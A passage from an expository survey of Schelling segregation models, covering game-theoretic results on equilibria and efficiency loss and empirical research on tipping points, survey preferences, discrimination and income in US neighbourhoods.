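Equilibria also exist on all trees and on cylinders made of two rings whose corresponding nodes are joined, even though the cycle above takes place on one such cylinder.

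### How much variety equilibria lose

In the variety-seeking jump game, the price of anarchy for total utility is

n(k − 1) / (n − M + 1)

where M is the size of the largest group. It is about 2.95 for three groups of 30, but 60 for groups of 88, 1 and 1. For equal groups it is at most k, which is also Li and colleagues' bound for variety-seeking swaps.

The loss can be larger if the score is the number of unlike edges. Suppose 50 As and 50 Bs live on a graph made of a 100-vertex clique and a 100-vertex ring, joined by one edge. If they all live in the clique, there are 2,500 unlike edges. If they fill the ring in alternating pairs (AABB...), each agent has one unlike neighbour and there are 50 unlike edges. This is an equilibrium for variety-seeking agents because each already has a neighbour of the only other type, so none can gain by moving.

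With equal groups, the loss of unlike edges is at most a factor of about Δk/(k − 1) in both the swap and jump games. The loss in the ring example is so large because vertices in the clique have about 100 neighbours. On regular graphs with very many types, the swap game loses almost nothing, while the jump game can still lose a factor proportional to Δ.

Li and colleagues also simulated swaps among two to nine types of agents on a wrapped board with four neighbours per square. Some runs began with a random placement and others with the segregated outcome of an ordinary Schelling game. In both cases, diversity-seeking agents nearly eliminated segregation. Difference-seeking produced more edges between unlike agents and more agents with an unlike neighbour, while variety-seeking brought more types into each neighbourhood. Neither achieved an even balance of types around each agent.

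### Ordered types with graded tolerance

People may mind some groups less than others. *Not all Strangers are the Same* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris, 2021) models this with a jump game in which the types are ordered, for example as young singles, couples, families with children and retired people. Each neighbour has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how far apart the two types are in this order, and an agent's utility is the average weight of its neighbours. If the weights for distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2, 0 and 0, a young single with one single, two couples and one family as neighbours has a utility of (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 1/2.

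With only two types, partial tolerance hardly changes behaviour. If an unlike neighbour has weight t, an agent with like-neighbour share s has utility

s + t(1 − s) = t + (1 − t)s

For any t below 1, this still rises with s, so an agent that has neighbours ranks places as it would with t = 0. The only change is that being isolated becomes worse than having unlike neighbours. Reducing agents' dislike of the other type therefore does not make them choose more mixed places unless the dislike disappears.

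With three types, the weights can change where agents go. Suppose a single gives weight 1 to singles, 1/2 to couples and 0 to families, and its neighbours are one single and one family. Moving next to one single and one couple raises its utility from 1/2 to 3/4. If all unlike neighbours had weight 0, the move would not raise its utility.

Some trees have no jump equilibrium whenever the weight for adjacent types is below 1. If agents fully accept the types next to their own in the order, and no others, every grid with four neighbours per square has a jump equilibrium. The construction fills the grid in order of type, so most agents live near similar types and agents from opposite ends of the order are rarely neighbours.

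More tolerance also limits how much total utility an equilibrium can lose. For n agents split into k types of equal size, the price of anarchy is at most kn/(Sn − k), where S is the sum of the weights. With 100 agents of four types, the bound is about 4.2 for weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and 2.0 for weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

### Types as numbers

*Schelling Games with Continuous Types* gives each agent a number, such as an age or income, instead of assigning agents to a few groups. It considers three costs: the average difference between an agent and its neighbours, the largest difference, and the share of neighbours whose difference from the agent exceeds a cutoff.

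If agents minimise the largest difference, every sequence of improving swaps ends, whatever the graph. To see why, list everyone's costs from highest to lowest. Suppose agents i and j make an improving swap, and let M be the higher of their two old costs. If the swap raises the cost of some other agent k, then i or j must have become k's neighbour. Say it is i. The difference between i and k is then k's new cost, and i's new cost is at least as large. Since i's new cost is below its old one, which was at most M, k's new cost is also below M.

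Therefore, no other agent's cost can rise to M or above, and the swapper whose cost was M now has a lower one. The first entry from the top that differs between the old and new lists is thus lower in the new list. The list can never return to an earlier state, so the swaps must end.

In this example, the numbers are ages:

```
40   40   40
  \   |   /
     45 --- 80 --- 30 --- 60
```

The 45-year-old's largest difference is 35 and the 60-year-old's is 30. If they swap, these fall to 15 and 20, but the cost of each 40-year-old rises from 5 to 20:

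```
Before   50  50  35  30   5   5   5     total 180
After    50  50  20  20  20  20  15     total 195
```

The total cost goes up, so it cannot serve as a potential function, but the sorted list falls at its third entry.

The proof does not work for averages, because one large difference may barely affect an agent with many neighbours but greatly affect an agent with few. If every agent's number is 0 or 1, the average-difference game is the ordinary two-type game with τ = 1, which has no swap equilibrium on the ten-vertex tree. On regular graphs, swaps end under all three cost functions.

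Jumps can again prevent agents from settling. Three agents with the numbers 0, 1/3 and 1 have no equilibrium on a ring of five places if an isolated agent has a cost of 1. The agent with the number 1 always wants a neighbour, and any agent next to it prefers to move beside the third agent. If an isolated agent has a cost of 0, jumps in the largest-difference game end on every graph, because losing a neighbour never raises an agent's cost.

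Overlapping neighbourhoods are part of the difficulty. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* has agents form separate groups instead, and shows that a stable arrangement always exists under the same three costs, for both swaps and jumps. At least one stable arrangement is always sorted, meaning that each group covers an unbroken stretch of numbers, as when runners form training groups by pace. Others are not sorted, so stability does not require the groups to separate completely.

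*Schelling Games with Continuous Types* reports simulations on a wrapped 50 by 50 board, with agents' types drawn at random between 0 and 1. The largest-difference game, the one in which swaps are guaranteed to end on every graph, also produced the strongest segregation. After swaps, 9,979 of the 10,000 neighbouring pairs differed by at most 1/2, compared with 9,779 in the average-difference game, about 9,400 in the cutoff game and about 7,500 expected in a random placement. The largest-difference game also took the most swaps to settle, about 16,500, compared with roughly 2,000 in the cutoff game.

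## What does the model explain about real cities?

People use Schelling's model to support three claims about cities. The first is that mild preferences could separate two groups. Proofs and simulations can settle this, because one plausible set of rules that leads to separation is enough. The second, much stronger claim is that mild preferences did separate the groups in a particular city. To support it, researchers would have to find out what residents wanted and which homes were open to them, then estimate how much segregation would remain without discrimination or differences in income. The third is that neighbourhoods tip, meaning that residents' behaviour changes sharply when the mix of groups reaches a measurable point. Testing this requires records of many neighbourhoods over time.

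Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others. A neighbourhood could tip because most of its residents are intolerant, so tipping by itself isn't evidence that mild preferences cause segregation. A city could also segregate gradually, without any neighbourhood tipping.

### Preferences in surveys

White Americans have often said in surveys that they want a larger share of neighbours like themselves than Schelling's agents required. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, summarise surveys from the early 1990s as showing that white respondents preferred neighbourhoods with about 10% minority residents and strongly avoided those with more than 25%. The 25% limit corresponds to a threshold of about 0.75, while Schelling's groups separated at 0.5. Such preferences could segregate a city, but they are not mild.

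In 1991, the geographer William Clark drew tolerance curves from the answers to those surveys and compared them with Schelling's. Clark's curves had different shapes, but they also suggested that a stable mixture was unlikely.

Attitudes have changed since the 1960s. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, cites a Gallup survey in which 25% of white respondents said in 1997 that they would move if black people came into their neighbourhood in great numbers, compared with 73% in 1966. Easterly also describes a study in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles in which interviewers showed people cards depicting neighbourhoods with different racial mixes. Only 30% of white respondents were willing to move into a neighbourhood that was 53% black.

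It is hard to know how well such answers predict behaviour. The researchers who reported the Gallup figures doubted that the trend matched what white families did when many black families moved in nearby. Someone who rejects a neighbourhood shown on a card may be thinking about schools or house prices as well as neighbours.

Clark and Fossett argued in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* that seemingly mild preferences can have strong effects in a city with many groups. In a city of four equal groups, for example, someone who wants half their neighbours to be from their own group wants twice the share that random placement would provide.

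### Thresholds or graded preferences

In 2006, the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare questioned whether preferences like those found in surveys would segregate a city. In their simulations, high segregation appeared only when people had thresholds. When people responded gradually to each change in a neighbourhood's mixture, preferences alone did not lead to segregation. Bruch and Mare took survey answers to suggest that real people respond gradually, so they concluded that racial preferences might not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

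Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in 2009 that Bruch and Mare's result depended on how much chance affected people's choices. With less chance, graded preferences could segregate a population at least as strongly as thresholds. Bruch and Mare agreed that the amount of chance matters, so the shape of people's preferences does not by itself determine how segregated a population becomes.

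A small calculation shows why. Suppose someone compares two neighbourhoods, and the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βd) to 1, where d is the difference in utility and β measures how much neighbours matter compared with chance. With a threshold of 1/2, utility is 1 if at least half the neighbours are like oneself and 0 otherwise. With graded preferences, utility is simply the like-neighbour share. These are the odds of choosing the neighbourhood with more like neighbours:

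| Like-neighbour shares | Threshold, β = 2 | Graded, β = 2 | Threshold, β = 20 | Graded, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | About 485 million to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% or 90% | 1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 403 to 1 |

When β is 2, people with graded preferences hardly distinguish between the first two neighbourhoods, and their moves are close to random. When β is 20, they nearly always choose the one with more neighbours of their own group, even when that group's share is high enough that people with threshold preferences no longer care. Zhang's agents, who separated almost completely, also had graded preferences.

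The dispute is therefore about how strongly real households respond to their neighbours, which simulations cannot measure. According to *Neighborhoods and Individual Preferences* (2024), simulations that track every agent can also be hard to interpret, because it is often difficult to tell which assumptions drive the outcome. Bruch and Mare had tried to address this problem by adding a simpler model that calculates the probabilities of moving between kinds of neighbourhood.

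### Estimating tipping points

Card and colleagues looked for tipping in US census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people. For each decade from 1970 to 2000, they used between 35,000 and 41,000 tracts in just over 100 metropolitan areas. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic white residents as minority and measured the change in each tract's white population over the decade as a percentage of the tract's total population at the start.

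Card and colleagues had to estimate each city's tipping point, since nobody knows it in advance. Their preferred method was to find the minority share at which a tract's white population grows at the city's average rate, with faster growth below that share and slower growth above it. Searching the data for a break will usually turn one up, even in random noise, so they used two-thirds of the tracts in each city to locate the point and the remaining third to measure what happened there.

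The estimated tipping points averaged about 12% minority in 1970 and 14% in 1980 and 1990, with wide variation between cities. White population growth was lower just beyond these points, by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. In a tract of 4,000 people, 12 points is about 480 white residents. The drops remained after Card and colleagues allowed for income, unemployment and types of housing, and elementary schools showed a similar drop in white enrolment in the 1990s. Not every city had such a drop. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for example, white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share.

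The estimated tipping points also varied with white attitudes. Card and colleagues built an index of these attitudes from survey questions on matters such as interracial marriage and the right to keep black people out of a neighbourhood. Other things being equal, the difference in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego was associated with a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points lower in Memphis. This supports the idea that preferences affect the tipping point, although the index measures fairly open hostility rather than the mild preferences of Schelling's agents.

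White population growth can drop without white residents fleeing. In the 1990s, in tracts with little open land, the white population fell at the tipping point by as much as the minority population rose, as it would in Schelling's neighbourhood with a fixed number of houses. In other tracts, most of the drop in white growth reflected slower growth of the whole tract, because builders put up fewer new homes. Rents did not change sharply at the tipping point, and house prices changed only modestly. In a separate study, however, Dorn found initial evidence that market forces strengthen tipping.

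In a follow-up paper, *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?* (2008), Card, Mas and Rothstein found that tipping went in one direction. Neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so they could stay mixed.

### Easterly's test

Easterly used the same census data and concluded that Schelling's tipping model largely failed. If w is a neighbourhood's white share and F(w) is the fraction of white people willing to live there, Easterly's version of the model predicts a change in white share of

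F(w) − w

This expression is zero at a tipping point, positive just above it and negative just below it. Neighbourhoods that start above the tipping point should therefore become whiter, and those that start below it should lose white residents.

Easterly fitted a flexible curve to the changes in white share in about 41,000 tracts between 1970 and 2000. The curve predicts that the white share fell by about 13 percentage points in tracts that were half white in 1970, 28 points in tracts that were 85% white, and 16 points in tracts that were entirely white. It predicts a rise only where the white share was very low in 1970. The overall pattern had no tipping point of the kind Schelling described, although nearly 10% of tracts lost at least 50 points of white share.

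When the curve could sit higher or lower in each of 202 metropolitan areas, only one, Johnson City in Tennessee, had a tipping point. Adjusting for income and population density made little difference for typical neighbourhoods. Data from the 1990s came closest to the model, but only in sparsely populated tracts, where the tipping point was above 99% white.

Easterly disagrees with Card and colleagues partly about what counts as a stable white share. Easterly looked for tracts whose white share rose, whereas Card and colleagues compared each tract's change with its city's average. The nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled over the 30 years while the white population grew by 15%, so the average tract's white share fell by 18.5 points. Relative to that average, Easterly's own curve looks more like tipping, because tracts that were more than about 98.6% white lost less white share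 than average and somewhat less white tracts lost more.

Easterly's curve has the same shape in every city, so it could smooth over sudden drops that occur at different points in different cities. Card and colleagues' method can find such a drop but doesn't show the neighbourhood's eventual racial mix. Easterly gives an example with three equal groups of white people, who want at least 30%, 60% and 90% of their neighbours to be white. A neighbourhood that falls just below 90% white tips, but it loses only the most demanding group and settles at two-thirds white.

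Easterly left open whether tipping had been common before 1970, a period without comparable data. Other factors might also have hidden tipping after 1970, and no set of adjustments could rule out all of them.

### Where neighbourhoods change

Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, used the same three decades of data to compare Schelling's two models. In their version of the bounded-neighbourhood model, households care only about the mix in their own tract. In their version of the spatial model, they also care about nearby tracts. According to simulations of both models, if households care about nearby tracts, tracts with the same largest group should cluster, and large changes should happen at the edges of those clusters. If only their own tract matters, change should be no more likely at an edge than anywhere else.

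The data from over 100 metropolitan areas favoured the spatial model. In 1970, 89% of residents lived in clusters of at least five adjoining tracts where their own group was the largest, and in 2000, 80% still did. More than half of the tracts whose white share fell by at least 25 percentage points in the 1970s lay directly on the boundary between a white and a minority cluster. When Davis and colleagues added tracts connected to the boundary by a chain of other such tracts, the proportion rose to about 80%.

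Mixtures also changed less abruptly at the boundaries than the bounded model predicted. In 1970, the average minority share fell from 76% just inside a minority cluster to 19% just outside it, and kept falling in the tracts beyond. By 2000, the drop at the boundary was from 70% to 29%. Some of this gradual change could arise because tract boundaries don't match the ones residents recognise, but Davis and colleagues point out that this would not explain why the drop became smaller.

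This was a problem for the earlier tipping estimates, because Card and colleagues had found the largest drops far from existing minority areas. Davis and colleagues started with the most striking case, Chicago in the 1970s, where white growth fell by about 30 points at a minority share of 5.7%. Some tracts below that share had lost nearly all their white residents, while others had more than tripled in size. Most of the fast-growing tracts were thinly populated suburbs. White people moving into new suburbs had raised average white growth below the supposed tipping point, which made the drop look larger.

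They then repeated Card and colleagues' analysis separately for suburban tracts, with fewer than 1,000 people per square kilometre, and two kinds of urban tract. One kind lay inside a minority cluster or within two tracts of its boundary, and the other lay further away. The table gives the estimated change in white population growth at the tipping point, in percentage points:

| Decade | All tracts | Urban, in or near a minority cluster | Urban, further away | Suburban |
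|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |

The estimates for the 1970s and 1980s are too small to distinguish from zero in urban tracts further from a minority cluster, which should have given the clearest evidence for the bounded model. The large suburban estimates are not evidence of white flight, since fewer than 4% of suburban tracts lost 25 percentage points or more of white share in the 1970s, compared with 25% of tracts in or near minority clusters.

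A suburb's white population can change greatly while its white share barely changes. If 1,000 white people move to a suburb with 980 white and 20 minority residents, the white population roughly doubles, but the white share rises only from 98% to 99%. When Davis and colleagues used white share instead of white population, the drop at the suburban tipping point was at most 1.6 percentage points. They attribute the suburban pattern to white households choosing new suburbs with few minority residents. Race still affected where people moved, but minority arrivals were not driving white residents out.

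In the latest version of their study, Davis and colleagues conclude that tipping in urban areas near minority clusters averaged less than half the size of the earlier estimates. The figures also depend on the statistical method. In a 2024 draft, they used newer techniques and excluded tracts whose population had grown by more than 60%, and all the originally significant drops shrank to almost exactly zero. The latest version keeps Card and colleagues' method so that the results can be compared. Card and colleagues had accepted that a steep but continuous decline would count as evidence of tipping, even without a sudden jump.

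Neither study can show that residents' preferences caused the changes. Davis and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive, because jobs, amenities and discrimination also vary from place to place.

### Discrimination, law and income

Many critics object mainly to using the model to explain American segregation. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a colleague's objection that segregation was "actively enforced and collectively sustained", not merely a by-product of innocent choices. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" as Americans practised it.

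Sellers, lenders and the law can segregate a city by keeping families out of neighbourhoods. Schelling did not deny this, since he treated individual choice as only one of three sources of segregation. But it is a reason not to read the model as a history of a city, because a family's address is weak evidence of its preferences if the family was kept out of other neighbourhoods.

Historical evidence nevertheless suggests that individual choice contributed to segregation. *Why US Cities Are Segregated by Race* (Shertzer and Walsh, 2016) uses neighbourhood data to show that segregation was already rising well before the Second World War. It estimates that white departures in response to black arrivals accounted for about a third of the increase in the 1910s and half in the 1920s. Those departures fit Schelling's account of how neighbourhoods change, but they don't show that the people leaving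 had only mild preferences. They also depended partly on organised exclusion, which concentrated black arrivals in a few neighbourhoods.

To see how much separation income alone could produce, imagine a city of 800 white and 200 black households, where a quarter of the white households and 60% of the black ones are poor. If all the poor households live in one district and the rest in another, the poor district has 200 white and 120 black households, and the richer one has 600 white and 80 black. Black households then make up 37.5% of the poor district and about 12% of the richer one.

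A common measure of segregation, the *dissimilarity index*, is the fraction of either group that would have to move to spread both groups evenly. In this imaginary city it is 0.35. Easterly reports an index of 0.75 for white and nonwhite residents of US metropolitan areas in 1970 and 0.53 in 2000. Income differences like those in the example would therefore explain some segregation, but not this much.

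Davis and colleagues also argue that if income were the main cause of segregation, households of different races with similar incomes would have lived near each other more often than they did, since White and minority incomes overlapped considerably. This counts against income as the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish between preferences and discrimination.

The causes also affect one another. Card and colleagues found lower tipping points in cities where white incomes were higher, other things being equal. In *The Impact of Racial Segregation on College Attainment in Spatial Equilibrium*, Gregory, Kozlowski and Rubinton (2022) include a wage gap, preferences about neighbours and extra barriers to moving as separate forces in one model. Researchers can use such a model to remove one force at a time and see how much segregation remains. The answer depends on how well they have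 measured each force, and this measurement is difficult when barriers keep people from acting on their preferences.

### Why a map does not reveal motives

Very different motives can produce the same pattern of segregation. In simulations, agents separated whether they avoided the other group, sought their own or preferred an even mixture. A law that confined each group to its own district could also produce a similar pattern. As Berg, Hoffrage and Abramczuk (2010) note in *Fast Acceptance by Common Experience*, Schelling's central observation was that patterns in a group need not reflect what its members intend.

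Measuring segregation more precisely does not solve this problem. In a review of segregation research, Logan and Parman distinguish between statistics calculated from where people live and models that try to estimate what people want and what limits their choices. The dissimilarity index is calculated from where people live, so two cities with the same index may have become segregated for different reasons.

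Observing how a city changes over time helps to explain its segregation, but several explanations can still fit the same changes. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the bounded model could reproduce any pattern in their data if each tract had its own unexplained attractions for each group. They prefer the spatial model because it produces clusters and changing boundaries without those attractions. But in *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026), a model of households sorting by income also concentrates change at the boundaries of clusters. That pattern is evidence that nearby places affect one another, but it doesn't show whether residents are responding to race, income or something else that varies with them.

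In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues compared homeowners on the same block who had a new neighbour of a different race either next door or slightly further away. Both groups had much the same schools, local services and housing market, so a difference in how often they moved would suggest a response to the neighbour next door. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door, and the result held after adjusting for income. This is good evidence that some households respond to their neighbours' race, as Schelling assumed, but it does not show how much of a city's segregation comes from such moves.
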